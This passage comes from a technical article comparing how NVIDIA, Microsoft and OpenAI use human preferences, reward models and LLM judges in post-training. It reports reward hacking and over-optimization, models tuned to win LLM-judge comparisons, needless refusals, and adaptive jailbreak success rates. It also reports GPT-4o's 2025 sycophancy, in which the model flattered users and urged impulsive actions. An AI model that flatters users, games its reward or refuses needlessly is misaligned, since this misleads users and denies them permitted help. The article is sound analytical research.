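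NVIDIA gives no measurements for this observation, so the size of the effect is unknown. Earlier evidence supports the remedy better than the diagnosis. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models delayed over-optimization, but larger policies did not over-optimize sooner. Those policies did not reason at length before answering, and modern policies that do may well be better at finding a reward model's mistakes. NVIDIA's experience is more relevant to current models, though less well measured than Gao and colleagues' results.

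InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy and wrote no reasoning. Ultra's GenRM takes much more compute to use, because a 550-billion-parameter model has to write an analysis for every comparison. For 3.5 Super, NVIDIA trained a variant of this GenRM with a penalty on the length of its reasoning, and ran it with a technique that predicts several tokens at once. Together, these two changes made training substantially faster.

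The GenRM and the policy both come from Ultra, so they may share blind spots. DeepSeek-V4's model, which judges itself, carries the same risk. The risk is smaller with Nemotron 3 because NVIDIA's judge is a separate network trained mainly on human labels.

From Super onwards, the GenRM could also follow principles, which are written criteria that NVIDIA supplies with the pair of answers. NVIDIA used them to steer Super's statements about its identity and its handling of safety. When given several principles, Ultra's GenRM scores and ranks the two answers under each one, then judges them overall, and only the overall scores count as reward. For 3.5 Super, NVIDIA instead used the average of the separate scores. NVIDIA does not explain the change, but an average gives every criterion a fixed weight, so one strong impression is less likely to decide the result.

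NVIDIA trained Ultra's chat teacher in several rounds of RLHF. After each round, the team ran internal chat benchmarks to find weaknesses and gathered data to address them. The team could change what the GenRM rewarded by changing the principles, without retraining it, which made the policy's faults easier to fix. The reward therefore reflected NVIDIA's instructions as well as the human preferences the GenRM had learned from.

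### Merging the chat teacher

Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialized teachers. NVIDIA found that as it added tasks to a single reinforcement-learning run, each field supplied fewer examples per batch, which diluted its training signal. Training separate teachers avoids this problem. NVIDIA then combined them using multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a method that began with MiMo-V2-Flash.

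The student, which is the model that will become the finished product, writes an answer to a prompt from one teacher's field. That teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each token. For the token y_t, with c_t standing for the prompt and everything before that token, the advantage is

A_t = log π_T(y_t|c_t) − log π_S(y_t|c_t)

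where π_T is the teacher and π_S is the student. The update changes the log-probability of each token in proportion to its advantage. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the advantage is 0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. Where the two agree, the advantage is zero.

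A_t equals −KL(π_S ‖ π_T) when averaged over the tokens the student might generate at a given position, so training reduces the student's divergence from the teacher on text the student generates. The teacher provides a separate signal for every token in a single pass over the answer, whereas a GenRM gives one reward for the whole answer.

This step is closely related to RLHF. The standard RLHF objective equals a constant minus β times the policy's divergence from the optimal policy. If the chat teacher were that optimal policy, moving the student towards it would be another way to maximize the same objective, without calling the reward model again. A real teacher falls short of the optimum, and the student can inherit its faults, as in DeepSeek-V4's merge.

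For 3.5 Super, the student and its teachers branched from the same checkpoint, taken after 120 steps of a reinforcement-learning run that already mixed verifiable and preference rewards. NVIDIA calls the chat specialist the alignment teacher. It trained this teacher mainly with RLHF, and also taught it to abstain when uncertain. The merge then had two stages:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
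| Steps | 30 | 40 |
| Prompts per step | 512 | 1,024 |
| Alignment teacher's share | 20% | 30% |
| Prompts for the alignment teacher | 3,072 | 12,288 |

The alignment teacher thus scored answers to about 15,400 prompts, or 27% of the total, with one answer per prompt. NVIDIA split the merge into stages because some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, while others, including chat, improved slowly. In stage 2, it therefore dropped the agentic and reasoning teachers and concentrated on chat and vision. To keep the earlier gains, it used a frozen copy of the stage 1 model as the teacher for the remaining prompts.

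In stage 2, NVIDIA also softened the target by replacing the teacher's probabilities with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. The advantage then cannot fall below log 0.8, or about −0.22, however low the teacher's probability for a token is. For example, if the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.0001, the advantage is −7.6 in stage 1 but only −0.22 in stage 2. NVIDIA says this stabilizes training once the student has already learned from one round of teachers.

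NVIDIA found that Ultra's merge closed 17% of the gap between student and teacher on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, and 88% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. On Multi-Challenge, which tests instructions given over several turns of conversation, the student scored slightly higher than the teacher. According to NVIDIA, the method works best when the student already writes some of the answers the teacher prefers, and less well when the student would rarely produce the necessary reasoning. A student probably does already write some answers with the tone, layout and length that a chat teacher prefers, which would make such a teacher easy to merge. But NVIDIA's stage-by-stage results for Ultra do not confirm this, because they include no test of open-ended chat.

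### A model's verdict and people's votes

NVIDIA's own chat benchmark has 3,713 prompts, each with an opposing answer taken from comparisons that people had voted on. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the model's answer against the opposing answer in both orders, with a correction for length. Nemotron 3.5 Super wins 52.7% of the time, a large improvement over Ultra's 34.3%, even though Ultra is more than four times the size.

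Human voters see little difference between the two models. On Text Arena, the current form of Chatbot Arena, 3.5 Super has a style-corrected rating of 1420 ± 12 and Ultra has 1426 ± 7. A 400-point lead on this scale means odds of ten to one. If we treat NVIDIA's opposing answers as a single opponent, win rates of 52.7% and 34.3% correspond to a lead of about 130 points for 3.5 Super. In the human votes, Ultra leads by 6 points, well within the margin of error.

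The corrections affect this result. Without any adjustment, Ultra leads by 32 points. With an adjustment for factuality, 3.5 Super leads by 55, though both ratings have wide margins of error. The ratings for 3.5 Super are also preliminary, based on only 2,328 votes. Still, none of the three versions shows a lead close to 130 points.

The disagreement extends to other companies' models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives both results for six models, although the two tests may have used different versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash.

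| Model | NVIDIA's chat benchmark (win rate, %) | Text Arena with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 61.0 | 1474 ± 5 |
| Inkling Small | 53.6 | 1404 ± 5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 52.7 | 1420 ± 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 49.8 | 1436 ± 4 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 47.0 | 1416 ± 4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 34.3 | 1426 ± 7 |

GLM-5.3 Flash ranks first in both tests, but the rankings hardly agree on the other models. Gemini ranks Inkling Small second and Ultra last, while people rank Ultra third and Inkling Small last. The rank correlation over the six models is only 0.14, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Six models are too few for a firm estimate, but a benchmark that closely tracked Arena votes would be unlikely to produce a correlation this low.

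3.5 Super may have scored high on the benchmark because its training resembled the test. In training, the GenRM compared the policy's answers with a fixed opponent's answer, and Gemini makes much the same comparison on the benchmark. NVIDIA also used its internal chat benchmark to track the alignment teacher's progress, which gave the developers a chance to favour whatever raised that score. The model may have learned to write answers that language models rate highly, as Tülu 3 and R1 may have.

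NVIDIA did not train Inkling Small, yet the gap between its two results is even more striking than 3.5 Super's. At least part of the disagreement must therefore come from the tests themselves, which use different prompts and correct for style differently. Gemini's judgments may also differ from Arena users' preferences. Training aimed at a model's judgments may have added to the disagreement, but these figures cannot show by how much.

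The human votes don't show that the alignment teacher failed, either. A model with 120 billion parameters matched one with 550 billion, possibly because of preference tuning. The cause could equally be four more months of progress in everything else, including better SFT examples and a trillion tokens of distillation from Ultra's base model. Comparing two versions of 3.5 Super, merged with and without the alignment teacher, would settle this, but NVIDIA appears not to have published that comparison.

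Even that comparison would miss some of the effect of preferences, because the recipe also uses them earlier. For Ultra's SFT data, another company's model, GLM-5, wrote several answers to each chat prompt, and a GenRM picked the best one, much as the reward model filtered answers in Llama 3. Ultra's instruction-following teacher also trained on RLHF data, to keep its answers helpful while it learned to follow strict rules. And 3.5 Super had already been trained with preference rewards before the alignment teacher branched off.

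### Before and after RLHF in Nemotron-Cascade 2

The closest thing to an ablation comes from the smaller model that Yang and colleagues trained. They ran RLHF from a single checkpoint, using the same kind of GenRM as Nano's, and during training they measured the policy on Arena-Hard v2, which scores hard prompts and creative writing separately.

| Training from the same checkpoint | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
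|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

RLHF added about 10 points on hard prompts and 30 on creative writing, which has no verifiable reward. Nothing else changed between these checkpoints, so this is much cleaner evidence of RLHF's effect than the comparison of 3.5 Super with Ultra. But the judge is again a language model, and the results for NVIDIA's larger models show how much such a judge can disagree with people. Yang and colleagues report no human votes for these checkpoints.

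Distillation from three teachers, one of them trained with RLHF, matched or beat RLHF in a third of the steps. Yang and colleagues present this as a gain in efficiency, and each step was also smaller, with 512 answers instead of the 2,048 in their RLHF settings. However, the step count excludes the training of the RLHF teacher. The results suggest that distillation copies preferences efficiently once a model has learned them. The higher score on hard prompts may be partly due to the other two teachers, which specialized in mathematics and in a mixture of other tasks.

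Reinforcement learning on strict instructions, such as a 200-word limit, could lower Arena-Hard scores, while later RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction following. The team therefore trained on instructions first, then used RLHF to recover the lost chat performance. The final recipe's RLHF stage lasted only about 30 steps, with a KL penalty of 0.03 to protect other skills.

RLHF did not harm instruction following when the team ran it only on answers with prior reasoning. Adding answers without reasoning made the benchmark gains slightly larger, but instruction following fell so far that later training could not fully restore it, so the team left those answers out.

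The finished Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 88.2 on hard prompts and 78.7 on creative writing, compared with 72.1 and 63.2 for Nano, which has the same base model. It also scored higher on IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar constraints, with 82.9 against 71.5. The two recipes differ in their SFT data, the order of their stages and how they compare answers, so the higher scores cannot be credited to RLHF alone. However, they show that one model can improve at both chat and following strict instructions.

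Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 18 points higher than Ultra on NVIDIA's chat benchmark but 12 points lower on IFBench, at 70.9. Its smaller size may partly explain the lower IFBench score, and so may the choice of teachers. Ultra had a teacher for instruction following and factuality, while neither stage of 3.5 Super's merge included one for instruction following.

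## Microsoft MAI-Thinking-1: human preferences combined with judges and rules

NVIDIA's GenRM learned mainly from human labels. For MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model from June 2026, Microsoft trained the reward model on human preferences alone. LLM judges and rule-based checks supply the rest of the reward, according to Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*. Microsoft ranks the rewards by priority, and for some requests the human preferences count only when the higher-priority rewards are tied.

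MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 35 billion for each token. Microsoft trained it without distillation from other companies' models. Its launch announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, argues that a model trained to imitate another remains tied to that model's design choices. Using human preference data fits this principle, since labels from another company's model would bring that model's preferences into the reward. It is less clear whether the LLM judges fit it, because Microsoft does not name the model behind them, though it used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to grade some of the finished model's benchmark answers.

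### Three specialists

Microsoft trained three specialist models from the same base model so that it could work on them in parallel. One solves problems in mathematics, science and competitive programming, and another repairs software and uses tools over many steps. The rewards for these first two come largely from known answers, unit tests and similar checks. The third specialist, for helpfulness and safety, covers instruction following, safety, honesty and style, where such checks capture only part of what makes an answer good.

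Microsoft AI trained all three specialists with GRPO, typically using 128 answers to each prompt. The objective it reports has no penalty for diverging from a reference model, which is the usual safeguard against over-optimization. The clipping is also loose, since a token's probability can fall to 0.4 times its old value or rise to 2.5 times that value before the clip removes the incentive to go further. The upper limit can increase to 5 times when the policy's choice of words becomes too predictable. Because the objective restrains the policy so little, preventing reward hacking depends mostly on the design of the rewards.

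### Scoring several answers together

The reward model began as a post-trained version of the same base model. Annotators from several outside companies viewed sets of answers side by side and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The reward model takes a prompt followed by all k answers in a set, and SFT trains it to output the k scores in order, as text. It therefore keeps the language model's usual output layer and does not need the Bradley–Terry loss. It outputs no reasoning, so it works as a scalar reward model even though its scores are tokens.

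Microsoft AI says the model's scores are better calibrated across answers when it reads the answers together. It can then compare them and, for example, give a 4 to an answer that is clearly better than one it would score 3.

It also makes the later scores noisier, because a language model writes from left to right and each score depends partly on the ones before it. Microsoft therefore runs the reward model once for each of the k answers, moving the first answer to the end each time. With four answers, the orders are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Only the first score from each run counts, so the model scores every answer with all the others in view but no earlier scores to influence it.

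The reward is the probability that this first score is a 5. For the first answer, with s_1 as its score, this is

r(x, y_1) = P(s_1 = 5 | x, y_1, y_2, …, y_k)

and the rotated runs give the same quantity for the other answers. Using a probability avoids most ties, which would be common if the reward were a whole number from 1 to 5. It also avoids the randomness of sampling a score. Microsoft AI found this reward more stable in training than the alternatives it considered, but does not say what they were.

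The choice also affects which answers the policy learns to write. Suppose the reward model gives a plain, competent answer a 100% chance of a 4, and a bolder answer a 60% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of each lower score. Both have an expected score of 4, but the bold answer gets a reward of 0.6 and the plain one gets 0. The policy therefore learns to write answers with a good chance of a 5 rather than answers that reliably get a 4. NVIDIA's GenRM training favours the median label, which would be 5 for the bold answer and 4 for the plain one, so the gap would be much smaller.

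The reward has the opposite problem among weak answers, because a 1 and a 3 may both have almost no chance of being a 5 and so receive nearly equal rewards. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies whatever difference remains. Rewards of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02 produce the same advantages (−1, −1, 1 and 1) as rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. On prompts where the policy does badly, noise in the reward model could therefore have as much influence as a real difference in quality.

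Rotation makes the reward model process every answer once per run. For four answers of 500 tokens each, it processes 8,000 answer tokens over four runs instead of 2,000 in one, plus the prompt each time. The number of answer tokens grows with the square of k, the number of answers. But each run generates only one token, far fewer than a GenRM generates.

Order may still affect the scores, because answer B always comes straight after answer A unless A is last. Microsoft does not disclose k or explain how it divided a group of 128 answers among these sets. If the sets were much smaller than the group, an answer's score would have depended partly on chance, as in Nemotron 3 Nano's circle of comparisons.

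Microsoft AI tested the reward model on held-out preference data and on annotator-rated answers from training runs. The second test is the better check for over-optimization, but Microsoft AI doesn't publish accuracy figures for either.

### Judges and rules

Microsoft AI uses LLM judges, usually with rubrics, to correct particular faults quickly, because a judge needs only a new prompt, whereas the reward model has to be trained on new preference data that takes time to collect. It uses rules for requirements that a program can check, such as a request to answer in one paragraph or in fewer than ten words. It found the rules less prone to reward hacking than the other rewards, and more robust to repeated training on the same prompts.

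Combining the signals also lets developers use one to offset another's bias. Microsoft found that judges with rubrics tend to make answers longer and more heavily formatted, and it used the reward model and the rules to counteract this. For length, the team determined an acceptable range for each prompt in advance and penalized answers outside it. An answer already within the range gains nothing by becoming shorter, whereas NVIDIA's relative length bonus for Nemotron 3 Nano always raises the reward of the shortest answer in a group.

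The judges follow a style guide that specifies few emojis, a professional tone by default, important information first and no flattering introductions. The guide reflects Microsoft's preferences, which may differ from the annotators'. Each judge gives 0 for a major fault, 1 for a minor one and 2 for none. Microsoft AI found that these coarse grades worked better than finer scales or rubrics written for each prompt, and suggests that a judge is harder to exploit when it has more freedom to interpret the standard.

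For V3.2, DeepSeek instead used a grader with a separate rubric for each general prompt. The two findings need not conflict, because a request for a recipe has specific requirements that a request for small talk lacks. Neither company published a comparison showing when each approach works better.

### Breaking ties with a second reward

Adding these rewards together would cause two problems. The rewards have different scales, so one that runs from 1 to 5 could outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1, even if the second mattered more. Their spread also varies from prompt to prompt, so no fixed set of weights would keep them properly balanced. Microsoft avoids simple addition in two ways, depending on the prompt.

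One method is lexicographic reward shaping, in which a lower-priority reward counts only if every answer in the group has the same score on the higher-priority one. For instruction following, the rules and rubric judges take priority over the reward model.

Suppose a user asks for a product description of fewer than 50 words, and the policy writes four descriptions. The table shows their GRPO advantages when only A and B meet the limit, and when all four do.

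| Answer | Reward model's score | Advantage if only A and B obey | Advantage if all four obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.00 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | −1.00 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.8 | −1.00 | 1.34 |

When C and D break the limit, they gain nothing from their higher reward-model scores. B also gains nothing over A, although it is the better of the two valid answers. When all four answers are within the limit, only their reward-model scores separate them.

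Large groups make complete ties rare. If each of 128 answers independently has a 95% chance of meeting a constraint, all of them will meet it in about one group in 700. Even at 99%, all will meet it in just 28% of groups. The rubric judges make complete ties even less likely, because Microsoft averages several judgements per criterion, and averages seldom match exactly.

This is more puzzling because, in its general recipe, Microsoft typically discarded prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 80% of the answers passed. If passing meant meeting the constraint, this filter would have removed every group in which all the answers met it. So either Microsoft used different settings for this specialist or the human preferences had little effect on instruction following. Microsoft AI does not report how often ties occurred, or whether near-ties counted.

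### Gating unsafe answers

Microsoft uses an LLM judge to check whether each answer complies with the company's safety guidelines. An answer that does not comply gets the lowest possible reward, whatever its quality. Answers that comply get a weighted combination of the reward model's score and the judges' grades.

Suppose the guidelines allow the model to answer only part of a request. Four answers have the same reward-model scores as before, but D also answers the forbidden part. For simplicity, the reward model supplies the whole quality score and the lowest reward is 0.

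| Answer | Reward model's score | Complies | Reward after gating | Advantage without the gate | Advantage with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | Yes | 0.2 | −1.34 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.4 | Yes | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| D | 0.8 | No | 0 | 1.34 | −1.34 |

Training would encourage D most without the gate, but the gate makes it discourage D most and favour C, the best of the safe answers. Lexicographic shaping would also have penalized D, with an advantage of −1.73, but A, B and C would each have received 0.58. Gating therefore lets the policy learn about quality even when some answers in the group are unsafe. If all four were unsafe, the safety judgement would provide no training signal.

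An audit of the policy's answers shows why Microsoft wanted a gate. The reward model still gave a score of 3 or more to 87.8% of the answers that violated the guidelines. A reward model trained on the preferences of annotators who favour complete, useful answers may well behave this way. Meta addressed this conflict between helpfulness and safety in Llama 2 with a cut-off on a separate safety score. A graded safety score might not have been enough for Microsoft, because in the audit such scores correlated at only 0.29 with judgements of whether an answer complied.

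The 87.8% figure is limited evidence because Microsoft AI does not report how many answers it audited or the equivalent figure for compliant answers. Without the latter, it is unclear whether the reward model distinguished the two groups at all. The training reward is also the probability of a score of 5, which may be small for an answer scored 3. Since GRPO compares answers within a group, a more direct test would count how often a violating answer received a higher reward than the safe answers to the same prompt. Still, a reward model that gives passing scores to most violations is a poor safeguard by itself.

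Because the gate relies on a judge, an unsafe answer that the judge wrongly passes can still earn a high reward. To address needless refusals, a separate judge grades how closely the answer matches the expected level of engagement, which may be full help, partial help or refusal, and this grade goes into the weighted mixture. According to Microsoft AI, the reward treats unsafe help and unnecessary refusal as two defects in one system, weighted by the severity of the possible harm. However, only unsafe help sends the reward straight to the minimum.

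### Where human preferences count

The reward model's place in this system varies with the behaviour that Microsoft is training.

| Behaviour | Main requirement | Role of the human-preference reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Rule checks and rubric judges | Counts when those scores are tied |
| Safety | A judge's verdict on compliance | Part of the mixture for compliant answers |
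| Style | Rules and safety requirements | Combined with judges that apply the style guide |
| Honesty | A judge's grade against a reference answer | None described |

To train honesty, Microsoft generates reference answers using search, and a judge grades the accuracy and expressed confidence of each response. The reward is highest for confident correct answers and lowest for confident errors. Abstentions are neutral, and correct answers with too much hedging receive a reduced reward. The training questions include obscure facts and false premises, where the right response is often to admit ignorance or correct the question.

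The size of the penalty for a confident error determines when the policy should guess rather than abstain. If a confident correct answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a confident error −1, the policy should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded 50%. With a penalty of −3, the threshold would be 75%. Microsoft does not publish its reward weights, so the threshold it chose is unknown. Separate rewards for accuracy and confidence give developers more direct control over hedging than InstructGPT's labelling instructions did.

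The reward model is trained entirely on human preference data, but much of the specialist's reward comes from model judges and from rules and guidelines that Microsoft wrote. The human preferences probably matter most for style, because the description does not limit their use there to breaking ties.

### A third of the samples and 2% of the tokens

Microsoft merged the specialists by running SFT on their answers, whereas NVIDIA used on-policy distillation. For the helpfulness and safety specialist, LLM judges and simple filters selected answers for style, structure, correctness and the absence of known defects. The table shows the composition of the data.

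| Source | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| STEM and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Agentic work | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

STEM and coding samples are on average about 26 times as long as helpfulness and safety samples, based on dividing each group's share of tokens by its share of samples. The 2% is rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 36. STEM and coding samples are longer because they include long reasoning before the answers to mathematics and programming problems.

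Neither share measures how much this training matters. SFT commonly averages its loss over tokens, so helpfulness and safety would supply only about 2% of the training signal. But the model learns more from some tokens than from others. It could already predict many of the steps in a long solution, while the first few words of a reply can determine whether it refuses. A small number of tokens may therefore be enough for it to learn tone or caution. Reading the 33% figure as a share of training effort would overstate the effort spent on this area, because the figure counts a short reply the same as a solution many thousands of tokens long.

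Microsoft AI found it important to balance the mixture by samples, and reports that the dominance of STEM and coding tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety in practice. It gives no results for other mixtures. Neither share includes the reinforcement learning that produced the specialist or the training that followed the merge.

That last stage was another reinforcement-learning run, based on the helpfulness and safety recipe. It was meant to improve safety and style and to reduce needless refusals. DeepSeek likewise kept R1's preference rewards for the end. Microsoft allowed up to 128,000 tokens per answer and kept a small proportion of STEM and coding problems in the mix, because performance on complex reasoning otherwise declined slowly over the run.

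Here too, the proportion of examples of one type can understate their influence on training, because Microsoft's reinforcement-learning objective gives every token in a batch equal weight. If 10% of the answers were to STEM problems and these were 26 times as long as the rest, they would contain 74% of the tokens. A small proportion of reasoning problems could therefore strongly influence a run aimed mainly at helpfulness and safety. Microsoft calls the run lightweight but does not disclose the proportion of reasoning problems, the number of steps or the scores before and after.

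### Blind comparisons with Claude

Microsoft had people compare the finished model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The 1,276 tasks were all in English, and 30% involved several turns of conversation. Experts wrote some, and others came from logs of Microsoft's consumer Copilot assistant. The tasks included open questions, brainstorming, writing and summaries. The researchers removed logged prompts that needed coding environments, image generation or external tools.

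The labelling company Surge AI managed the raters, who were native English speakers and had passed tests of skills such as fact-checking. Microsoft AI describes the comparison as blind. For each task, a rater first marked whether each answer had major, minor or no problems on each of five qualities, using a search engine to check facts. The rater then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale from −1.5 to 1.5. In the table, positive scores favour MAI-Thinking-1. The scores for individual qualities run from −1 to 1 and have a margin of error of 0.02.

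| Result for MAI-Thinking-1 | Against Sonnet 4.6 | Against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Won / tied / lost | 49% / 6% / 45% | 43% / 5% / 52% |
| Overall preference | 0.07 ± 0.06 | −0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Conciseness and relevance | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Style and tone | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Completeness | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Factuality | −0.02 | −0.03 |

MAI-Thinking-1's lead over Sonnet is small. The average preference of 0.07 is about a seventh of one 0.5-point step on the overall scale. If each task counted as one independent comparison, the four-point gap between wins and losses would have a 95% margin of error of about five points, so it is compatible with a tie. The average preference is slightly stronger evidence because it also reflects how clearly raters preferred each answer. If wins and losses were equally strong, a four-point gap could produce an average of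 at most 0.06, so MAI-Thinking-1's wins were probably clearer than its losses.

MAI-Thinking-1's scores for individual qualities are consistent with how it was trained. It beat both Claude models on conciseness and style, which the style guide, length limits and human preferences all targeted. It had no such advantage in instruction following, completeness or factuality, and raters still preferred Opus overall. Better style can evidently win many comparisons without making up for weaknesses elsewhere. But Microsoft did not compare the model with an earlier version of itself, so the style advantage could also come from the model's SFT examples or from habits of the Claude models that raters disliked.

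Human ratings also help interpret the automated tests. On IFBench, which uses programs to check whether responses meet precise constraints, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 69 and Sonnet scored 50. Yet raters found no real difference between the two in following instructions, and Sonnet did slightly better on two other instruction-following tests. Microsoft's training used open-source rule checkers, including some from the researchers behind IFBench, so MAI-Thinking-1's large lead on that test may partly reflect practice on similar constraints.

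These comparisons are more convincing than a win rate from an LLM judge, but the setting may have favoured Microsoft. The evaluation tasks and the prompts for style and honesty training both came from Copilot logs, so MAI-Thinking-1 had been trained on similar requests. Microsoft does not name the companies that collected its preference data, so Surge's raters may also have helped to train the reward model. It reports strong agreement between raters but gives no figure.

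### Safety results and missing experiments

Microsoft measured safety mainly with LLM judges. On its internal benchmark, MAI-Thinking-1 balanced safe responses to harmful requests with helpful responses to harmless ones better than Sonnet 4.6 did in five of eight categories. However, Microsoft also used its internal safety evaluations to decide which versions of the model could advance towards release, so MAI-Thinking-1, unlike Sonnet, had been selected partly for doing well on this kind of test.

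MAI-Thinking-1 did less well against attempts to trick it. Attacks that adapt to the model's replies succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 26.4% against Sonnet and 25.1% against Opus. The Claude figures include the effect of any safety filters that Anthropic runs around its models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. MAI-Thinking-1 was still open to many attacks even though its training penalized every detected violation. Microsoft's own testers worked mostly in English and did not cover tool use, which can allow a model to take harmful actions as well as give harmful answers.

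The largest gap is that Microsoft did not publish a run without the reward model, or one in which AI preferences replaced the human ones. Either would help to show whether the human data was worth its cost. Microsoft also did not disclose the number of human ratings. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* does not fill these gaps. It omits the training time and refers readers to the technical report for most other details.

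Microsoft has since completed pretraining of a larger base model, MAI-Base-2. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion for each token, but does not describe any preference tuning. In November 2026, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced models for coding, cybersecurity and images. At the time, Microsoft's website still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as the company's reasoning model.

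## OpenAI: two faults traced to reward signals

OpenAI described InstructGPT's training in detail in 2022, but it appears to have published no comparable account of the models that have run ChatGPT since. Some of the best evidence about its later training methods comes from its explanations of two faults, both of which it traced to reward signals. In 2025 it explained why an update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and in 2026 it explained why its models had begun to mention goblins. Its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, add some details about human feedback and graders.

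### The update that flattered users

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it completed the rollout the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday night, the company responded by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

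OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin" and welcomed the second, published on May 2, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. Most of what is known about the training comes from the second post.

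### How OpenAI was training GPT-4o

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. It started with a pretrained model, did SFT on ideal answers written by people or existing models, and then ran reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate the model's answers.

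OpenAI says those signals cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The process still follows InstructGPT's outline, but with several signals instead of one reward model. In the post, OpenAI doesn't name the reinforcement-learning algorithm, give the signals' weights, or say which signals came from trained reward models.

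The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not identify that signal, but the most likely candidate is a reward model trained on hired annotators' comparisons, as in InstructGPT.

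Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the combined reward at first scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes takes 0.4 off this lead. Suppose also that the reference model writes the two answers equally often and that β, the price of moving away from it, is 0.2. The formula for the optimal policy then gives these results:

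| Changes included | Lead of the candid answer | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 5% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 27% |
| All three | −0.2 | 73% |

A team testing one change would find flattery in 5% of answers, which it might well miss or accept. The reward moves in equal steps, but the policy depends on it exponentially, so the last step increases flattery far more than the first. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI doesn't say it adds its signals together, though its mention of their "relative weighting" suggests something similar.

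### What a thumb measures

An annotator compares answers, but a ChatGPT user normally sees only one and may not rate it. A thumbs-up for a flattering answer therefore doesn't show that the user preferred it to a candid one. Users also vote early, when they can tell whether advice is pleasant to read but may need weeks to find out whether it was good.

A thumbs-down is also more informative than a thumbs-up. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up can mean either that the answer was right or that it agreed with the user. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses and thinks this probably amplified the shift.

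OpenAI does not explain how it turned the votes into a reward. In reinforcement learning the policy writes new answers that no user has seen, so the company almost certainly trained a model to predict the votes, much as Meta did for the characters in its messaging apps. Such a model would add its own errors, but even a perfect one would have rewarded agreeable answers if users voted for them. This case differs from ordinary over-optimization because the votes themselves may have been a poor guide to what was good for people.

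The two posts differ slightly on how new the signal was. In the first, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a regular part of teaching its models to apply the Model Spec. In the second, it says the April update "introduced an additional reward signal" based on the same votes. These accounts could both be true if OpenAI had previously used the votes differently, such as to choose training examples, but it doesn't say so.

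OpenAI also calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen the memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The clearest test would be to retrain the update without the thumbs reward and compare the two models. OpenAI has published no such comparison, so although the post is strong evidence that thumbs data entered the reward, it is weaker evidence of how much of the flattery that data caused.

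### Why the tests let it through

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions.

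The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and they had not been asked to look for sycophancy.

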